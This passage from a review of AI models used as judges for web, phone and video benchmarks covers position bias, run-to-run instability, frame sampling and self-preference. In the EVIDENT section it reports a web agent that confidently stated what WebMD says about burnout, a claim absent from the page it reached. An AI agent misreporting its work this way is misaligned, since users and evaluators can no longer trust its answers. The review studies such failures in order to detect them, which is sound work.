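However, giving a judge text as well as a picture doesn't always help. In the web study by Lù and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also received a text outline of the page. They conclude that the extra information distracts the judge, but the evidence is weak because the judge recognised more of the real successes with the outline (81.7% against 78.3%).

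### Stronger judges can reject too much

Replacing GPT-4o with o4-mini, a model built for longer reasoning, made WebJudge stricter and improved its estimates of agents' success rates on the web tasks of Xue and colleagues. GPT-4o overestimated the success rates of all six agents, by an average of 7.8 points, while o4-mini underestimated all six, by an average of 3.8 points.

o4-mini, the stricter judge, rejected many successful runs from AgentRewardBench. Its precision was higher than GPT-4o's (82.0% against 73.7%), but its estimated success rates were off by an average of 10.5 points, compared with 5.9 for GPT-4o. People found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 55.1% of its WebArena tasks, but o4-mini passed only 33.3%. o4-mini ranked the four agents correctly, but it reduced Claude's lead over the GPT-4o agent from 12.8 points to 1.2.

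A developer who wants to collect successful runs as training examples may prefer such a judge because it passes fewer failures, but it is less suitable for reporting a success rate. Wang and colleagues found the same split on phones. Among the runs that nearly every method misjudged, one model mostly rejected successes and another mostly passed failures.

### Did the agent ever see the answer?

When a task requires an answer, an agent can give a plausible one without doing the work. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to find out what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied confidently that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, but the page it had reached was a list of loosely related search results that did not contain that statement.

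The benchmark contains 220 tasks in English and Korean, each with a list of facts that the agent must check on the website. The judge decides whether the answer completes the task, whether the agent's screenshots contain the required facts, and whether those screenshots support the answer's main claims. An agent that answers correctly from memory can pass the first test but fail the other two. The screenshot tests detect skipped steps without requiring every agent to follow the same route, since any page that shows the required fact, such as a price or opening time, counts.

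The judge first extracts the visible text and relevant visual details from the screenshots. It then matches this evidence to the required facts and the agent's claims, and finally decides whether the evidence supports them. The main judge is Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model. It matched human labels on 91.3% of 126 runs, with a kappa of 0.864.

With the same judge and the same runs, the extraction step raised agreement with people from 58–72% using the raw screenshots to 89–97% using extracted evidence. Agreement improved in short runs as well as long ones, so the large number of images can't be the whole explanation. The judge apparently had trouble finding and comparing details even when there were fewer screenshots.

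This is a much larger gain than Wang and colleagues saw from any elaborate method on phone tasks. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A judge may need one or two clear screens to decide whether an agent set an alarm, but to trace every claim in an answer, it has to find several small details without confusing them. The models also differed, so the two studies don't show that extraction would help every judge.

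Extraction can also lose evidence. In one case from Nam and colleagues, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge's notes left out the visual details that showed this. Most of the judge's disagreements with people involved tasks that depend on images, badges or layout, where a written summary is most likely to omit something important.

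## Why do judges get individual cases wrong?

A judge can miss something a video shows, or detect it and still reach the wrong verdict. These errors need different remedies. Extra frames may help a judge that missed a brief collision, but they won't correct a bias toward whichever video it receives first.

A narrow question can often show whether a judge failed to see something in a video or saw it and gave it too little weight. Suppose a judge gives full marks for physics to a video in which a person has three hands. A researcher can ask the judge how many hands are in the frame. A wrong count suggests that the judge didn't see the video correctly. If the count is right, the judge had the evidence but didn't weigh it enough in the score.

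### What judges overlook

In *RoboJudge*, Ma and colleagues describe failures by four judges on videos of robots and human hands. GPT-5.5 missed duplicated stickers and extra hands. MiMo-Embodied-7B, a model built for robotics, missed a cloth that abruptly changed shape and manipulators that vanished. VideoScore2, a model trained to score generated video, gave credit for completing a task even though the refrigerator door stayed closed. Qwen3-VL-32B reported that a bottle had reached its target pad when it had landed beside the pad.

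GPT-5.5's physics prompt listed extra fingers and objects that appear or disappear among the faults to look for, so vague instructions don't explain its mistake.

The refrigerator and the bottle suggest a different problem, which is that the judge may report the ending described in the instruction without checking that it happened. A benchmark can test for this by having the judge score one clip against two opposite instructions, such as "open the refrigerator" and "leave the refrigerator closed". A judge that gives full credit for both is relying more on the wording than on the video.

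### Would more frames help?

Judges usually receive a sample of a video's frames, so they can miss the decisive moment. If the frames are T seconds apart and an event lasts d seconds, the chance that at least one frame shows it is d/T, or 1 if the event lasts longer than the gap. If a gripper touches a cup for a tenth of a second, the chance that a frame shows the contact is 20% at two frames per second, 40% at four and 80% at eight.

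Ma and colleagues found that denser sampling did not make GPT-5.5 more accurate, even though it should help judges. GPT-5.5's correlation with human scores was 0.620 at two frames per second, 0.618 at four and 0.620 at eight. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B improved from 0.363 to 0.401 between two and four frames per second and then stopped improving.

One reason may be that many faults persist across frames. A refrigerator door that never opens is closed in every frame, so the fault was visible to VideoScore2 at any sampling rate. More frames can also introduce errors. In *LabInstruct*, seeing more frames led GPT-5.6 Sol to confirm more laboratory steps, including some that people rejected.

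The result at eight frames per second needs some caution because the standard setup in *RoboJudge* sends at most 32 frames. If that limit also applied in this test, a clip of eight seconds or longer would have supplied 32 frames at both four and eight frames per second. The limit wouldn't affect the comparison between two and four frames per second for clips shorter than eight seconds, and GPT-5.5 didn't improve in that comparison either.

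The best way to find the cause of a wrong verdict is to show a person only the frames that the judge received. If the person can't tell whether, for example, an arrow hit its target, the sampling is at fault and the benchmark needs more frames around that moment. Otherwise, the judge misread frames that contained the answer.

Training results also suggest that frames often contain enough information. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on videos with human-checked scores, and the correlation between its scores and people's rose from 0.40 to 0.72, apparently at the same frame rate. Before training, it scored physics higher than people did on 73.3% of the videos. Afterwards, it scored too high on 29.1% and too low on 27.5%. A uniform drop in scores wouldn't have raised the correlation, so the model must also have become better at telling good videos from bad ones.

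Other judges are too strict. Among the existing judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave physics scores that correlated best with people's, but it scored lower than people on 65.5% of the videos. Counting how often a judge scores above and below people reveals this error.

### Preferring whichever comes first

Position bias is a tendency to favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers test for it by showing the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Each candidate comes first once, so an unbiased judge would pick the two positions equally often.

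Norman and colleagues measured position bias as the distance between the first position's win rate and 50%. On MT-Bench, which uses written answers, the bias was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.045 for GPT-4o and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4, which is almost two years newer than GPT-4o, had a larger bias of 0.083. The small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest, 0.192, so one position won about 69% of the time. All the models had their built-in reasoning switched off.

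A judge can have a low average position bias even if many of its verdicts depend on the order of the candidates. If it always picks whichever candidate comes first in 10% of pairs and whichever comes second in another 10%, the two effects cancel out and its average bias is zero, but a fifth of its verdicts depend on the order. A benchmark should therefore also report the share of pairs for which swapping the candidates changes the verdict.

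The share of verdicts that changed was typically about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test of objective correctness. For GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so harder questions don't make every judge less consistent.

Judges have the same problem with images. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five open judges on generated images, and all five favoured the image shown first. When each pair was shown in only one order, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first image 62.5% of the time.

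### Asking in both orders

Asking in both orders can remove the bias as well as expose it. Suppose that q is how strongly the judge prefers image A on quality, and b is the bonus it gives to whichever image comes first. Both are in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means that the judge is equally likely to choose either image. Then

preference for A when A comes first = q + b

preference for A when A comes second = q − b

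The sum is 2q, and the bonus has disappeared. This works exactly only if the bonus is the same in both orders.

Many benchmarks instead count votes and record a tie when the two orders give different winners, which is safe but loses information. With q = 0.5 and b = 0.8, the judge has a 79% chance of choosing A when A comes first and a 43% chance when A comes second. The most likely outcome is one vote each, which counts as a tie even though the judge prefers A. Among images that people had ranked highly, Qwen3-VL-8B's two votes disagreed on 45% of pairs.

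Chang and colleagues compared several ways of using Qwen3-VL-8B to pick the best image from a group. In the table's last column, 0% is the average human rating of a random pick, and 100% is the rating of the best image.

| Method | Requests for eight images | Pick changes when the images are reordered | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each image alone | 8 | 0% | 31.0% |
| Show all images together | 1 | 62.5% | 27.6% |
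| Compare pairs in one order | 28 | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Compare pairs in both orders and count votes | 56 | 15.6% | 35.1% |
| Compare pairs in both orders and add log-odds | 56 | 0% | 38.0% |

The last method also drops an image if another image beats both it and every image it beats. This method chose better than the others but still captured well under half of the possible gain. Even without position bias, a judge can prefer worse images.

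Some closed judges return only text, so a benchmark can't add up their log-odds. It can instead ask several times in each order and compare how often each candidate wins, but this costs more. Scoring each video alone, as *VibeVideoBench* does, avoids order effects, but close candidates then often receive the same score.

### When a worse candidate changes the winner

A judge's choice between two images can also depend on which other images it is shown. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B compared three images made for the same request, A, B and C, and chose A. Chang and colleagues then added image D, which was made for a different request and which the judge had scored 1.1 out of 10. The judge switched from A to B.

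To see how common this is, the researchers took the three images that people had ranked highest for each of 300 requests and added a fourth. The judge had to score the fourth image at least one point below the top two, and choose each of those two over it in a direct comparison, whichever was shown first. The researchers tried up to fifty such images, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner changed with the image added. As a control, they added fifty nearly identical copies of one bad image, with tiny changes in brightness, position and compression.

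For Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner depended on the added image in 40.1% of the groups with different bad images and in 9.0% of the groups with the copies. Across the five judges, the gap between the two rates ranged from 22 to 31 percentage points.

These figures come from a search through fifty images, so they don't show how often one random addition changes a result. Adding a single bad image changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice of winner 26.8% of the time, and adding a plain grey square changed it 22.4% of the time. The content of the added image therefore mattered little in a single trial, and the presence of a fourth image was enough to change many choices.

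Most of these were close calls. The gap for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 points to 8.8 when the original three images were ones people had ranked first, fifth and ninth.

Showing the judge only two images at a time solved the problem, and with the both-orders method the gap was at most 1.4 points for each of the five judges. Averaging over different orders didn't solve it, because the extra image was still present each time.

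The evidence on closed judges is limited to one small check, in which images chosen because they changed the winner Qwen3-VL-8B picked had no clear effect on Claude Opus 5.5. But asking Claude the same question again changed its answer in about 18% of groups, enough variation to hide a moderate effect. The check also doesn't show whether images chosen specifically for Claude would have changed its answers.

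Video benchmarks that show the judge several clips together could have the same weakness. *Video-Bench* showed GPT-4o clips in groups so that they could serve as references for one another. If a benchmark adds a new generator to the group, the scores of the old ones may change even though their videos haven't. Its builders can test for this by adding an obviously bad clip and checking whether the order of the others stays the same.

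### The same question, a different answer

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable word. Even at zero, a judge can give a different verdict when it is run again on the same case.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of written answers 50 times each. The flip rate for a pair is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

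flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

At a temperature of 1, the average flip rate was 13.6%. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most of the variation came from a minority of pairs. More than a quarter of the pairs had flip rates above 20%. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so a test with more obvious differences would probably show fewer flips.

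At a temperature of zero, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the remaining flips may be due to position bias, because the study shuffled the order of the answers between runs. One pair still had a flip rate of 50%, which is what a judge would produce if it always chose the first answer and each answer came first half the time.

In a larger test, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) kept the order fixed and ran four newer judges ten times at a temperature of zero, using the same model version. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 4.9%. The highest rate for any judge was 9.7%.

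A possible cause is that servers process many users' requests together. The grouping can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Ayyagari treats this as a hypothesis and didn't test it.

Among the comparisons where Gemini's verdict ever changed, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict changed in only about one comparison in eight. Its top three and top five therefore contained the same models in every run. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in roughly half of the pairs of runs.

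Running the judge several times exposes this variation, and taking the majority verdict reduces it. In Yagubyan's test, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Taking the majority of three runs raised this to about 90%, and eleven runs raised it to 95%. The less stable half of the pairs needed 15 runs to reach 90%. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own usual answer, which may be wrong.

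The wording of the prompt can also change the majority verdict. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating the original prompt would not have revealed this, so a benchmark should also test a second wording.

### Why repetition does not cure bias

Repeating a judgment, like averaging over many videos, cancels only random errors. Suppose video B is better, but the judge picks A in 70% of runs because A comes first. The majority verdict from eleven runs in that order will be wrong 92% of the time.

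Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges and found two that were highly repeatable but clearly biased. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability (its agreement with itself when given the same items again) of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.988 and 0.125. No other judge combined a reliability above 0.95 with a bias above 0.10, so stable judges aren't usually this biased, but it's impossible to identify the ones that are from reliability alone.

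A benchmark that runs the judge ten times should split those runs between the two orders, because using one order for all ten would reduce random variation but not position bias.

### Verdicts that depart from the rubric

A judge can also give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from its own scores for each quality. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Arena-Hard-Auto. The judges compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale.

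The researchers tried to predict the overall verdict from the five scores:

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

The β values are the weights that fit the judge's verdicts best. A second version of the formula also allowed for combinations of criteria, such as style mattering more when both answers are correct. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts the formulas did not explain.

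| Judge | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of this variation is not evidence of bad verdicts. The prompt asked judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the type of question, so a judge could reasonably give more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in a poem. One set of weights for all questions would not fully explain those differences.

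Another part may come from verdicts that the program couldn't find in the judge's reply. It recorded these as "no preference", whatever the judge had scored on the five criteria. Such failures can be common. In an early trial by Ayyagari, the program couldn't read about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, so the main test used a stricter reply format. Counting unreadable replies separately from real ties exposes this error and takes almost no extra work.

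Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on the five criteria were closely correlated, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs. The judges may have formed a general impression of each answer and repeated it five times. If so, a detailed rubric provides little more information than a single score.

Some video benchmarks, including *LabInstruct*, prevent the first problem by calculating the overall result from the judge's separate answers. But a fixed formula can't stop a general impression from influencing every score. A benchmark can test for this by damaging only one quality, for example by removing a film's soundtrack. The score for sound should fall. If the score for picture quality falls too, the judge isn't scoring the two separately.

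## Do judges favour their own outputs?

In the most complete test on video, two of three judges rated their own model's videos about a sixth of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did. Both results have other plausible explanations, and the differences barely affected the ranking. Tests on text have had conflicting results.

### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It is only one of several reasons why a judge might give its own work a high score:

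score = quality + leniency + family bonus + own-model bonus + random error

Self-preference is a bonus that a judge gives to outputs from its own model. It differs from leniency, which is a tendency to score higher than other judges do, whoever made the output. It also differs from a family bonus, which goes to outputs from related models, as when one OpenAI model judges another.

Comparing a judge's scores for its own outputs with its scores for other models' outputs controls for the judge's leniency, but not for differences in the quality of the outputs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of story ingredients from a list of 200, then score all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had chosen them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79. Nearly every judge rated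 Kimi's sets among the best, so much of the high score Kimi gave them was deserved.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles, then compared their own summary of an article with one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, they were asked which summary was better and which one they had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

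The study had no human ratings of the summaries, but it compared the judges with one another. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 judges quality in the same way, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own only 30% of the time. For every pair of models, the two self-preference rates added up to more than 100%. Therefore, either at least one model in each pair favoured its own summaries, or the two valued different qualities in a summary.

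The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both became more than 90% accurate. Across the trained models, the preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with the ability to recognise them.

Two checks made some other explanations less likely. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, so training on recognition had not created it by itself. The judges also rated the trained models' summaries no better than the originals, so higher quality couldn't explain the stronger preference.

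Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The models chose between two summaries for both questions, so training them to pick their own for one question may also have taught them to pick it for the other.

### Do judges prefer predictable text?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed an explanation that doesn't require a judge to recognise its own text. Language models write by choosing likely words, so a model's own text is usually predictable to it. A judge that scores predictable text higher will therefore favour its own.

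Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to token i, given the earlier tokens. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of one half, and 10 if every token has a probability of one tenth.

Before testing this explanation, the researchers measured GPT-4's bias against human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people preferred the other model's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 118 of 278 cases (42.5%). The difference between the two rates, 0.520, is their measure of self-preference.

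An unbiased judge could also get a "bias" close to 0.520. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 95% of pairs, and that the voter and the judge are each right 90% of the time, independently. Most votes against GPT-4 will then be mistakes, and the judge will usually disagree with them. It will agree with 89.5% of the votes for GPT-4 and 35.7% of the votes against it, a difference, or "bias", of 0.54. Measuring how much of the 0.520 is self-preference would have required an equally capable judge from another company to assess the same pairs.

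The evidence about predictability comes from other models, because the researchers couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities. They tested six open judges. Most preferred the answer with the lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. At similar perplexities, most of the judges also treated their own answers much like other models' answers. This supports predictability as the explanation for self-preference in those open models, but extending it to GPT-4 is a guess.

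### How to tell the two explanations apart

If judges prefer their own text because they recognise it, they should favour it even over equally predictable text from another model. If they prefer it because it is predictable, they should favour any predictable text and give no bonus to their own text when it is unusual.

A researcher could test whether recognition or predictability explains self-preference by having the judge's own model write in an unfamiliar style while another model imitates the judge's usual style. People would first have to rate the texts so that the researcher could match them for quality. If the judge preferred its own model's texts, that would support recognition, while a preference for the imitations would support predictability. The comparison at similar perplexities by Wataoka and colleagues is a partial version of this test, and its results support predictability.

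Another approach is to keep the text the same and change the author's name. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own on one of two collections of news articles. The labels had no clear effect on these models with the other collection, or on Llama 2 with either collection.

Chae and colleagues told the judge that a set of story ingredients was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", without naming any model. The same set scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale with the "own" label, no matter who had chosen it. All ten judges gave higher scores with that label. Relative to unlabelled sets, Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 gave lower scores to sets labelled as another model's.

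These results show that a judge's scores can depend on what it is told about authorship, but not that it can identify its own work without a label. In the unlabelled test, judges scored their own outputs only 0.003 points higher after the researchers allowed for output quality and judge leniency and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

Chae and colleagues count this as evidence against predictability, because each model's choices followed a consistent pattern that should have been familiar to it. But people had fixed the wording of every ingredient in advance. The sets therefore didn't contain the models' own phrasing, and the null result may not apply to ordinary text.

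The label effect is a reason for video benchmarks to hide authorship thoroughly. A file name, watermark or closing credit that names the model could have the same effect as a label in the prompt.

### Comparing several judges on the same videos

The residual method estimates self-preference by comparing a judge's score for its own output with other judges' scores for the same output. It has two steps:

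adjusted score = judge's average score for a system − judge's average score for all videos

residual = judge's adjusted score − average of the other judges' adjusted scores for that system

Subtracting the judge's average score for all videos removes its general leniency. Subtracting the other judges' average adjusted score for the same system's videos then removes the effect of that system's quality, as far as those judges have measured it correctly. If a judge gives its own videos an average of 4.2 and all videos an average of 4.0, its adjusted score for its own videos is +0.2. If the other judges' adjusted scores for those videos average +0.1, the residual is +0.1.

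Diao and colleagues applied this method to the three panels in *VibeVideoBench*, each of which includes a competing model. They used the 1,886 videos that all three panels had scored on the four qualities other than sound. GPT-5.6 Sol provided these scores for the mixed panel, so the comparison covers three individual models. A positive number in the table means the judge favoured the agent's videos more than the other two judges did.

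| Agent that made the videos | Gemini 4 Argon as judge | Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.21 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.03 (own) | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.16 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
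| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.32 | +0.12 | +0.20 (own) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.22 | +0.16 (own) | +0.05 |

Flash and Sol each gave their own agent a higher residual than any other. Both residuals have 95% intervals of about ±0.07 or ±0.08 points, which exclude zero. Argon showed no clear preference for its own agent and rated the two Gemini agents together 0.12 points lower than the other judges did.

Flash's result may reflect how it scores weak systems in general rather than self-preference. Flash gives mostly 4s, which narrows the gap between strong and weak systems. Once the average score of a judge like this is subtracted, its scores will look too high for weak systems and too low for strong ones. Flash's residuals follow this pattern, and its own agent is the weakest of the nine. A straight line fitted to its residuals for the other eight agents predicts about +0.3 for an agent as weak as its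 own, which is higher than the actual +0.16. The prediction is rough because Flash's agent is much weaker than the others.

Sol's result is harder to explain this way, because its other residuals don't rise as the agents get weaker. But the result depends heavily on which judges Sol is compared with. With three judges, the residuals for each agent add up to zero, so one harsh judge makes the other two look generous, and Argon was very harsh on Sol's videos. The difference between two judges' adjusted scores is two thirds of the difference between their residuals, so Sol rated its own videos about 0.35 points higher than Argon did but only about 0.05 higher than Flash, which has no obvious reason to favour an OpenAI model.

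Sol's videos did worse in the blind human vote than the panels' scores implied, so Argon's low scores may have been closer to human opinion. But Sol probably lost some votes because its videos lacked sound, which the residuals don't account for.

### How much could it change a ranking?

In *VibeVideoBench*, a bonus of 0.20 points from one panel raises the three-panel average by less than 0.07. Diao and colleagues also corrected for leniency and then rescored each agent using only judges from outside its family. The order of the nine agents stayed the same, but Astra's lead over Opus fell from 0.034 points to 0.018.

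Without the leniency correction, Opus would have overtaken Astra, but only because the panel excluded for the OpenAI agents was lenient. Dropping a judge for some systems but not others can itself bias the results.

With only one judge, the self-preference bonus would apply in full. On the mixed panel's scores alone, the videos by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 3.96 and those by GLM-5.3-Flash averaged 3.89. Removing a bonus of 0.20 from four of the five quality scores would lower Sol's average to 3.80, below GLM's. Self-preference of this size can change the order of systems with similar scores, though it can't move a poor system to the top.

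### A taste that all judges share

The residual method can't detect a bias that all the judges share. If every judge adds half a point for neat on-screen captions that people find distracting, captioned videos score too high, but the residuals don't change.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides evidence that language models' shared preference for model-written text can be much stronger than their preference for their own output. It reanalyses a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues, in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so the results form a grid of five writers and five judges.

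In such a grid, the own-model premium is the average of the five cells where a model judges its own text minus the average of the other twenty. The premium was 1.9 percentage points across all three types of description (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large one is unlikely, but the result doesn't rule out a premium of 2 or 3 points.

The preference that the models shared was much larger than the residuals, which were close to zero. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%. Looking only at the residuals would therefore have missed a gap of 41 to 59 percentage points between the judges and human opinion.

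The experiment covers models released up to 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. However, the analysis uses public data that others can check.

More recently, Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work. Quality doesn't justify this preference, but the models could be favouring model output in general rather than their own in particular. To test this, each model would also have to compare the human work with other models' output.

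### Why recent tests disagree

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that multimodal judges favoured their own outputs. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images, then scored all 54,000 captions with and without human reference captions. The researchers standardised each judge's average scores, then standardised the results again across the judges for each caption writer. A positive result for a model's own captions means that it rated them unusually highly.

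All twelve scores were positive in both versions of the test. With reference captions, GPT-4o had one of the lowest, at 0.55, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 2.64 and InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, had 3.02. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, all twelve would be positive about once in 4,000 tries.

The size of the bias is less clear, because the scores are in standard deviations rather than rating points. With twelve judges, the highest possible score is √11, or about 3.3. InternVL's 3.02 means that its rating of its own captions was far from the other eleven ratings, which were close together. The gap in points could still have been small.

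Yang and colleagues tested 20 judges of written answers and found bias both for and against the judges' own answers. They used pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, so that neither was clearly better. They measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when neither was its own.

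Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%.

The baseline doesn't show whether other judges also favoured LongCat's answers. If they did, part of LongCat's apparent self-preference was a preference common among judges, though not shared by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The residual method would reveal this because it compares different judges on the same answers.

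A strict answer key seems to leave less room for bias. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested models with questions about images and videos and had Claude Opus 5 grade the written answers. Claude received a human reference answer and a list of required points, but not the images or videos. Judges from OpenAI and Google gave the same verdict on more than 95% of answers. Grading its own answers lowered Claude's score by 0.44 percentage points, so it showed no sign of favouring itself.

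The captioning judges had to decide how good a description was, while Claude only had to check whether an answer contained specific facts. This could explain why one test found self-preference and the other didn't, although the models also differed. Most video benchmarks fall between these cases. Scoring aesthetics depends much more on taste than checking a rubric item such as "the arrow reaches the target".

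### Families and training data

A benchmark that stops models from judging their own outputs may still let them judge those of closely related models. In the captioning test, judges built on Qwen language models tended to favour one another, with positive scores in 9 of 12 combinations. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, favoured two of its successors. Koyama and colleagues think shared training material explains this, since one successor reused LLaVA-1.5's training data and the other used descriptions written by a later LLaVA model.

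A judge can favour a model that learned from data the judge wrote, even if the two come from different companies. *Preference Leakage* (2025) named this problem and, according to Żatuchin's review of the evidence, found judges favouring related models. The review also cites a study in which open judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although they never scored their own output. In the experiment with product, paper and film descriptions, however, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no preference for each other's text. That experiment included only one pair of models from the same company, so it is weak evidence about families in general.

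Leakage is hard to rule out with closed models, because outsiders can't inspect their training data. Koyama and colleagues found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, and couldn't determine the cause.

### How could the bias reach a video?

A judge that shares its model with the coding agent behind a video is judging its own work almost as directly as if it were grading an essay it had written. But the two explanations for why judges favour their own written text don't fully apply to video. A judge that produces only text doesn't calculate the probability of a picture, so perplexity applies only to the words in the video, not to how it looks.

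In *VibeVideoBench*, the judges' preferences don't follow the tools that their own agents use most. Tools matter here because a judge could favour the visual style that its own agent tends to produce. Gemini 4 Argon and the two Claude agents most often drew their frames with the cairo library, but as a judge, Argon favoured the Claude videos and not its own. Flash and Astra both relied mainly on graphics captured from a web browser, yet Flash was harsher on Astra than on any other agent.

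Shared blind spots are another possible cause. In one captioning example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a stack of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. It gave this caption a perfect score, while most other judges scored it below their average. Gemini may have misread the picture in the same way both times. An agent that checks its own frames and misses a distorted hand could miss it again as a judge. This would inflate its score even if it had no preference for its own style.

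The link is less direct for a video generator such as Sora 2 or Veo 3. GPT and Gemini judges don't paint those generators' pixels, but models from the judge's family may have had a role in other parts of the process:

- A language model may expand a short request into a detailed prompt. If the judge then compares the video with the expanded prompt, it is checking the video against its own family's wording.
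- A language model may write the tasks or the rubric. GPT-5 drafted the checklists in *RULER-Bench*, where it was also one of the judges. In *VibeVideoBench*, language models drafted the tasks from real requests and other sources, and both models and people reviewed the rubrics. Every system faces the same rubric, but it may suit a system that shares the writer's assumptions about what a good video contains.
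- A language model may describe the clips used to train the generator. The generator then learns which pictures go with that model's descriptions, and a judge from the same family may describe the finished video in the same terms.

A direct test needs judges and generators from at least two companies. Suppose a GPT model and a Gemini model both score videos that Sora 2 and Veo 3 have made for the same requests. The company preference is

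(GPT's score for Sora − GPT's score for Veo) − (Gemini's score for Sora − Gemini's score for Veo)

Subtracting Veo's score from Sora's removes each judge's overall leniency, and comparing the two judges' differences removes any quality difference that both score equally. If GPT gives Sora 4.1 and Veo 4.0, while Gemini gives them 3.6 and 3.8, the gap between the judges is 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3 points. This doesn't show which judge is biased. If people rate the two generators equally, GPT accounts for 0.1 of the gap and Gemini for 0.2. If people prefer Veo by 0.2, Gemini's difference matches theirs and the whole gap comes from GPT.

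## What happens when a benchmark's only judge changes, refuses or is withdrawn?

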